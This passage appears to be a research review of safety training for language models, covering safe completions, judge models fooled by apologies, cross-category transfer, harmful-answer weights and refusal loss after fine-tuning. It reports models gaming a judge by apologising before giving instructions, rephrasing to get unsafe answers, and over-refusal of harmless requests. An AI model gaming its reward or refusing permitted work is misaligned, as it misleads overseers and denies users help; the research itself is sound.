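High-level answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones. Leaving out the steps did not stop models from revealing weak points or useful strategies. Answers that changed the task were much safer. For example, a model asked which flats burglars prefer could give residents a checklist for securing their own building.

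The models chose how to answer, so they may have given high-level answers mainly to the most dangerous prompts. If so, rewriting those answers as help with a safer task might reduce the unsafe rate by less than the table suggests. Even so, the 58% unsafe rate is strong evidence that vague answers can't be assumed safe, and that specific help with a legitimate goal makes a better training example.

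Whether a model answers safely still depends on how the prompt is worded. When Uppaal and colleagues tried five paraphrases of each dual-use prompt, the models answered all five safely only 53% of the time. In another 25% of cases, they answered only some of the paraphrases safely, so a persistent user could get an unsafe answer by rephrasing. GPT-5.4 gave the most useful safe answers to dual-use prompts of any model tested. When it failed, it could often recognise, if asked separately, that the request called for a limited answer. More examples that explain why a request is risky may not fix these failures. The model also needs practice in keeping a long answer within the limit.

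Hate and physical violence were among the safest subjects in this test. Across all subjects, models handled requests for plans more safely than requests for explanations or troubleshooting. A developer expanding data on criminal planning should therefore include questions such as "Why didn't this work?" as well as "How do I do this?"

### Whether a judge rewards good manners

Safe-completion training relies on models to score the responses, and these judge models can mistake politeness for safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of an answer and asked 11 judge models whether the original or the apologetic copy was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, but most judges chose the apologetic copy, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time.

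With a reward like OpenAI's, this error could teach the model to apologise and then give the instructions. If an apology raised the safety score for the car theft instructions from 0 to 0.7, their reward would also rise from 0 to 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 for the safe overview.

In a more realistic test, where judge models compared answers from different models, apologies changed a model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The judge models are also old, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't train a model on their scores. OpenAI's human reviewers also rated the safe-completion model's answers slightly safer, which is some reassurance. If the model had learned only to get high scores from its judge, people who never saw the policy would have had less reason to agree with that judge, although polite wording can sway people too.

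Dual-use prompts deserve the most checking. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, Uppaal and colleagues' judge differed from human raters by an average of 0.78 points for dual-use prompts, but by only about 0.2 for benign and malicious ones. A developer could score each response with and without its apology and have people read those whose scores change.

### When to teach a flat refusal

It is better to teach the model to refuse when the user has made a harmful purpose clear. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should then decline politely, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. For example, the model should tell a user when a gym closes, but not if the user has just said they plan to attack someone who trains there. A safe completion that gave only the closing time would still help the attacker.

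Refusal also makes sense when even a partial answer could do serious damage. For cyberattacks, OpenAI still trains its models to refuse prohibited requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of them in a jailbreak test, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This seems a reasonable use of context if the flags are accurate.

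These refusals can usually include a brief reason or an offer of legitimate help. A bare "I can't help with that" has few advantages beyond its simplicity and its strong results on harmful prompts in Jin and colleagues' small models.

A bare refusal may endanger a user at risk of self-harm. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes training a model to give supportive answers instead, using 167 plain self-harm requests and 357 disguised ones. These examples were enough for the model to learn to respond this way, so a developer may be able to add this exception without rebuilding the whole dataset.

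## Whether training in one harm category protects the others

Training a model to refuse requests for help with burglary may also make it safer when someone asks for help with harassment. If so, a developer wouldn't need hundreds of examples in every category. Experiments on small models have found a good deal of such transfer, but models trained in one category are usually less safe than models trained in many.

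### Five hundred examples from a single category

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They then made copies of it and trained each on another 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples for the broad copies covered many categories, including harassment, weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, while those for each narrow copy covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

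To write the safe responses, the researchers had the untrained model answer each harmful request, then had a larger model criticise and revise the answer according to a written constitution. Of the four constitutions they used, one was based on the consequences of acts, one on strict duties, one on virtues and one on deferring to humans. All four led to a refusal when a user requested ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, but the reasons differed.

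The researchers tested the models on 240 HarmBench prompts, with five answers to each. This table gives harmful compliance rates averaged over the four constitutions:

| Test category (prompts) | No safety training | Many categories | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Misinformation (54) | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
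| Illegal acts (53) | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Harassment (21) | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Other harm (18) | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| All (240) | 92% | 9% | 25% | 13% |

Even the worst narrow model, trained on harassment under the constitution about deferring to humans, cut harmful answers from 92% to 36%. But every narrow model was less safe overall than the broad model with the same constitution.

For a stricter test of transfer, the researchers chose one harm category for each kind of narrow model and removed any training requests that touched on it. Two of the 700 candidate harassment requests also involved chemical or biological harm, and none of the 700 about illegal acts involved misinformation. The harassment-only models gave harmful answers to 32–44% of the chemical and biological prompts, compared with 8–14% for the broad models. The models trained on illegal acts gave harmful answers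 to 13–29% of the misinformation prompts, compared with 3–24% for the broad models.

One way to express this is as the share of the broad model's improvement that the narrow model achieved:

share of improvement = (rate before − rate after narrow training) / (rate before − rate after broad training)

On average, training only on harassment achieved about two thirds of broad training's improvement on chemical and biological harm, and training only on illegal acts achieved about 86% of its improvement on misinformation. Two thirds isn't enough for a subject as dangerous as chemical and biological harm, where the harassment-only models still gave about four times as many harmful answers as the broadly trained models.

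The 9% rate on chemical and biological prompts after training on illegal acts is weaker evidence of transfer. The researchers removed only misinformation from that training data, so it may have contained requests about drugs or weapons. Their chemical and biological category is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes a question about where to buy party drugs in a separate test set.

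Under all four constitutions, the models trained only on illegal acts did slightly worse on illegal acts than the broad models did. Perhaps varied examples teach a model more about what harmful requests have in common, or the test prompts didn't closely resemble the training requests. Either way, training on 500 examples from a weak category may not improve a model's safety in that category more than training on a broad mixture with far fewer examples from it.

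These models almost never refused requests to begin with, though, so learning to refuse anything would have helped them in every category. A commercial chatbot under repair already refuses most harmful requests and fails on particular ones. More examples about harassment might do much less to fix its remaining failures on chemical weapons than they did for a model that had never learned to refuse.

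Del Pinal and colleagues don't report an over-refusal rate either, and the 500 helpful examples may not have kept it low. A possible sign of this is that the broad model taught to defer to humans gave no clear answer to 70% of the statements about duty in an ethics questionnaire, compared with 11% for the model before safety training.

### Whether the model learns a character

The researchers designed their experiment as the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They suspect both effects occur because training brings out a character the model had already learned to imitate from the text it was first trained on. A model that learns to act like a considerate person when asked about bullying might then act like one when asked about poisons.

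Training on harassment examples changed the model's answers to abstract moral questions on the 360-statement ethics questionnaire. Before safety training, the model took the utilitarian side (that the right act is the one with the best results) on 61% of the relevant statements and the side of strict duty on 63%. After training on harassment under the consequentialist constitution, the figures were 84% and 32%. Under the constitution about duties, they were 35% and 96%.

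This fits the idea of a character, but the training responses also used the language of each theory, such as the statement in one response that every person has "inviolable dignity". A model could learn to repeat such phrases and agree with similar statements without acquiring a consistent character.

The constitution also affected how well safety transferred. Among the broad models, the one trained on virtues was safest, with a harmful compliance rate of 4.4%. Among the harassment-only models, the consequentialist one was safest, at 18.5%, compared with 22.0% for the one trained on virtues. A developer who chooses a constitution by testing familiar categories could therefore choose one that works less well on unfamiliar categories.

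Safety training also transferred between topics in a model that handles images. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only on direct harm refused 73.4% of biased requests in a held-out test, and a model trained only on bias refused 78.5% of directly harmful ones. Both rates were higher than before training. But on another held-out test, the bias-trained model refused only 25.6% of requests.

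### A mechanism shared across harm types

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a model uses some of the same internal parts to produce different kinds of harmful answers, which makes transfer easier to explain. They looked for the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that a model needs to write a harmful answer.

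They collected harmful answers from models whose refusals they had bypassed, and calculated this for each weight w:

importance = w × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss on the harmful answer, which is low when the model is likely to produce that answer. A large negative value suggests that setting the weight to zero would make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers left alone any weights that were also important for ordinary tasks, then set the most important remaining ones to zero. They zeroed 0.0005–0.001% of the model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

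Removing these weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers prevented the model from refusing. Weights identified from answers about malware also mattered for hate speech, physical harm and adult content. The researchers excluded malware requests that overlapped with the test category, such as one for malware that steals personal data when the test category was privacy. The important weights for two kinds of harm overlapped substantially, but almost none of them were also important for answering trivia questions.

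The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, so writing harmful answers and recognising harm seem to depend on largely separate weights.

If safety training changes the shared weights, examples about one category should make a model safer in others, as they did in the experiment with Mistral-7B. The evidence that it changes them is indirect, because Orgad and colleagues removed weights instead of adding training examples. They show that the weights are necessary for many harmful answers, but not that ordinary safety training changes them.

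The type of training may also matter. The researchers examined OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer has released versions from each stage of training. In the version from after supervised fine-tuning, removing the weights mostly made the model refuse more, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers blocked refusals. In the version from after preference optimisation, removing the weights also reduced the model's ability to write harmful answers. This gives developers a reason to try preference pairs as well as example responses, though the stages also differed in other ways, so preference optimisation may not have caused the change.

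Sharing could also have drawbacks. The altered models followed ordinary instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about personal finance. Shared parts might also explain why political refusals spread to unrelated subjects in *Safety for Whom?*. If so, a developer who expands one category should check for over-refusal in all of them.

### Signals specific to each category

Models also represent some harms in ways the shared part doesn't capture. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, measured these differences in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 11 harm categories, they wrote 100 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmful request was for a plan to grow cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless one replaced the cannabis with heirloom tomatoes.

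Subtracting a model's average hidden state on the harmless requests from its average on the harmful ones gives a direction, v, for each category. The researchers calculated a general harm direction in the same way, using pairs from all the categories, and removed it from the category's direction:

category signal = v − (v · u)u

Here u is the general direction, scaled to length one. If the signal for hate had three units along u and two at a right angle to it, this would leave only the two at a right angle.

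The researchers then added each leftover signal to a model's hidden states while it read a harmless request, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The signal for hate, harassment and violence and the signal for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. The signals for illegal activity, physical harm, child abuse and privacy had smaller effects, and others, such as those for fraud and malware, had little effect. The ranking was very similar across models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

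This suggests that hate needs its own examples. Training on fraud and burglary may strengthen the model's general response to harm but leave out much of what distinguishes hateful requests. Nobody has tested this by adding training data, and a strong signal might instead mean that the model already recognises hate well and needs fewer examples.

Recognising harm also didn't always lead to refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal for hate made the model call harmless requests harmful 60.6 percentage points more often, but made it refuse only 1.0% of the requests it had previously answered. The signal for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of such requests. More examples that only identify hateful requests might not help a model like this, because it may already recognise the harm but fail to respond suitably.

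The paired requests also limit what the experiment can show. Requests about cannabis and tomatoes differ in subject as well as harm, so some of the leftover signal may reflect the subject. That could explain why several signals had little effect on judgements of harm.

### Losing refusals without losing the ability to recognise harm

Safety training can weaken when a company later trains the model for another purpose, such as customer service, even if the new examples contain nothing harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them.

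Training on general instructions weakened refusals the most. Training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca weakened them in all 21 versions of the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 points. School maths problems weakened them in only three, all versions of OLMo-2-13B, and medical exam questions in none. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca it began to give a plan, but after training on maths problems it still refused.

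There are two possible explanations for a lost refusal. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but respond differently. To find out, the researchers built a simple classifier, called a probe, that separated the two kinds of request using the original model's hidden states. They then applied the same probe to each fine-tuned version and calculated

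retention = separation in the fine-tuned model / separation in the original model

Separation is the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. A retention of 1 means the probe separates the two groups as well as before.

At the end of the user's request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions. Even a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests had hidden states that clearly marked them as harmful. Retention differed slightly later, at the last piece of fixed text before the model begins its answer, where the median was 0.38 in versions with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the others. Retention at this point tended to be lower the more compliance had risen (rank correlation −0.87).

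A developer in this position probably doesn't need to teach the model again what burglary or hate is. Examples that connect requests involving them to a refusal or a safe completion should be more useful, and fewer may be enough. But Cao and colleagues haven't tested this repair, and their probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The probe was also less reliable on requests from other sources. At the end of those requests, median retention was 0.84 in the versions with weakened refusals, so fine-tuning may damage recognition somewhat.

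Their main results combine all harmful requests, so they don't show whether models stop refusing hate sooner than criminal planning. Developers need to retest each category after any later fine-tuning. They also need to test the exact version they plan to release, because training the same model on the same dataset with different random seeds changed harmful compliance by as much as 26 percentage points.

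Fine-tuning can also make a model write nonsense. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of incoherent answers that make safety judgements unreliable. If a judge counts nonsense as safe, a model that has only become worse at writing could appear to be good at refusing. Cao and colleagues sensibly had their judges label incoherent answers separately.

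### Choosing a few examples to keep safety

A company can mix some safety examples into its later training data to help the model keep refusing harmful requests. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared ways of choosing these examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added 50 to 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset.

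The researchers first sorted the safety examples into four behaviours: refusing a harmful request, answering a harmful request safely, refusing a harmless request, and answering a harmless request. In trials with 50 examples of each kind, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers most. The researchers also used a language model to label the examples by harm category so that they could choose equal numbers from each.

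The table shows average harm scores, from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm), on 700 test prompts. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Equal numbers per category | Equal numbers, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
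| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Refusals spread evenly over the categories gave the most reliable results. A method that chose examples by their similarity to known harms sometimes did better, but the researchers ran it only once at each size. This method produced their headline result, a 41% lower harm score with 100 added examples. Those examples made up about 0.5% of the training data, not the 0.05% given in the abstract.

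The advantage of careful selection was largest at 100 and 150 examples and almost gone by 500. On SALAD-Bench, a test with disguised requests, 150 balanced refusals reduced the harmful compliance rate to 20.4%, while 150 random ones reduced it to 27.4%. With 500 examples, the rates were 7.8% and 8.7%. A developer who has 500 good examples may gain little from careful selection, at least on average scores like these.

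It is also unclear how much balancing the categories helped. With 100 examples, balancing alone improved the score by 0.02, and restricting the balanced sample to refusals improved it by another 0.23. The comparison lacks a random sample of refusals, which would show whether balancing still helps when all the examples are refusals. Average scores could also hide a benefit in the weakest category, where balanced data might matter most.

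The experiment only partly tests whether safety survives later training, because the main model appears to be the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to lose. Pham and colleagues also tested models that already had safety training, including Llama-3-Instruct. With 100 added examples, its harm score was 0.70 when the refusals were balanced and 0.83 when they were chosen at random. They don't give its score before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of its original safety survived.

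Over-refusal on XSTest rose with the number of safety examples, as in the earlier dose tests. The refusals in this dataset often explain the danger or suggest a legal alternative, so the results don't show that flat refusals would work as well.

### Topic, wording and response style

A dataset can cover every harm category and still be narrow. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 examples, spread evenly over crime, violence and hate. If all the requests are short English questions and all the responses begin with the same apology, the model has seen little variety in how people ask or how it should answer. This table separates the three kinds of narrow coverage:

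| Narrow in | Example | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Requests about burglary but not fraud | A category or subcategory left out of training |
| Wording | Only questions that begin "How do I" | The same topics as commands, stories or longer conversations |
| Response style | Every safe response is the same apology | Requests that call for safe completions, and labelled responses in varied styles |

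The training examples in a harm category may not cover all of its topics. Examples about hate, for instance, may concentrate on a few racial and religious groups, and the 21-model audit found uneven results across demographic groups. The experiment with Mistral-7B suggests that training will provide some protection on the missing topics, but a developer has to test each one to find out how much.

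Testing this may not take much computing. Del Pinal and colleagues trained all their safety models in a few hours on one high-end chip. Using the 12 categories in MLCommons' taxonomy, a developer could train 12 copies of a small model, each on all but one category, and compare them with a copy trained on all 12. If leaving out fraud barely affected the fraud results but leaving out hate raised harmful compliance on hate from 5% to 20%, the developer should probably add examples about hate next. A large chatbot might behave differently, so the developer would still have to confirm the result on it.

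A model can also fail on a familiar topic when the wording is new. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples phrased as questions protected a model less well against commands than against questions. The improvements from MSafeTemp, however, extended to languages left out of training.

In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, training a model to refuse harmful questions about pictures barely changed how often it refused harmful requests to locate something in a picture. Training on requests to locate things made the model refuse both kinds of harmful request more often, but it then also refused 55% of one set of harmless questions. Refusals a chatbot learns in conversation may therefore not carry over to tasks such as searching, browsing or marking up images.

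Narrow response styles are easy to overlook because every example may be correct. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited data used to train guard models. In WildGuardMix, the public collection that also supplied seed prompts for MSafeTemp, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "harmless". In another dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label "harmful". A guard trained on such data may learn to judge a response by its style instead of its content.

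Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe responses, seems to reduce this problem. It includes 5,200 added responses written by a language model, some of which explain the danger, offer other help or move the conversation to a safer subject. Feng and colleagues found that two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it depended much less on style. The guards differ in other ways too, so the added responses may not account for the whole improvement.

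Developers may be able to repair existing guards without new data. The researchers switched off 0.7% to 8.6% of the internal components in seven guards, which greatly reduced the guards' dependence on style with little change in average accuracy. For new training data, a developer can count how often each common opening phrase appears with each label. If a phrase always has the same label, the developer should add responses that open with that phrase but have a different label, and people should check these by reading the whole response.

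A developer can use the same count to check a chatbot's training data for the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues described. If every example that mentions a religion ends in a refusal, the developer should add harmless questions about religion with full answers, and mixed requests where the model can help with one part and decline the rest.
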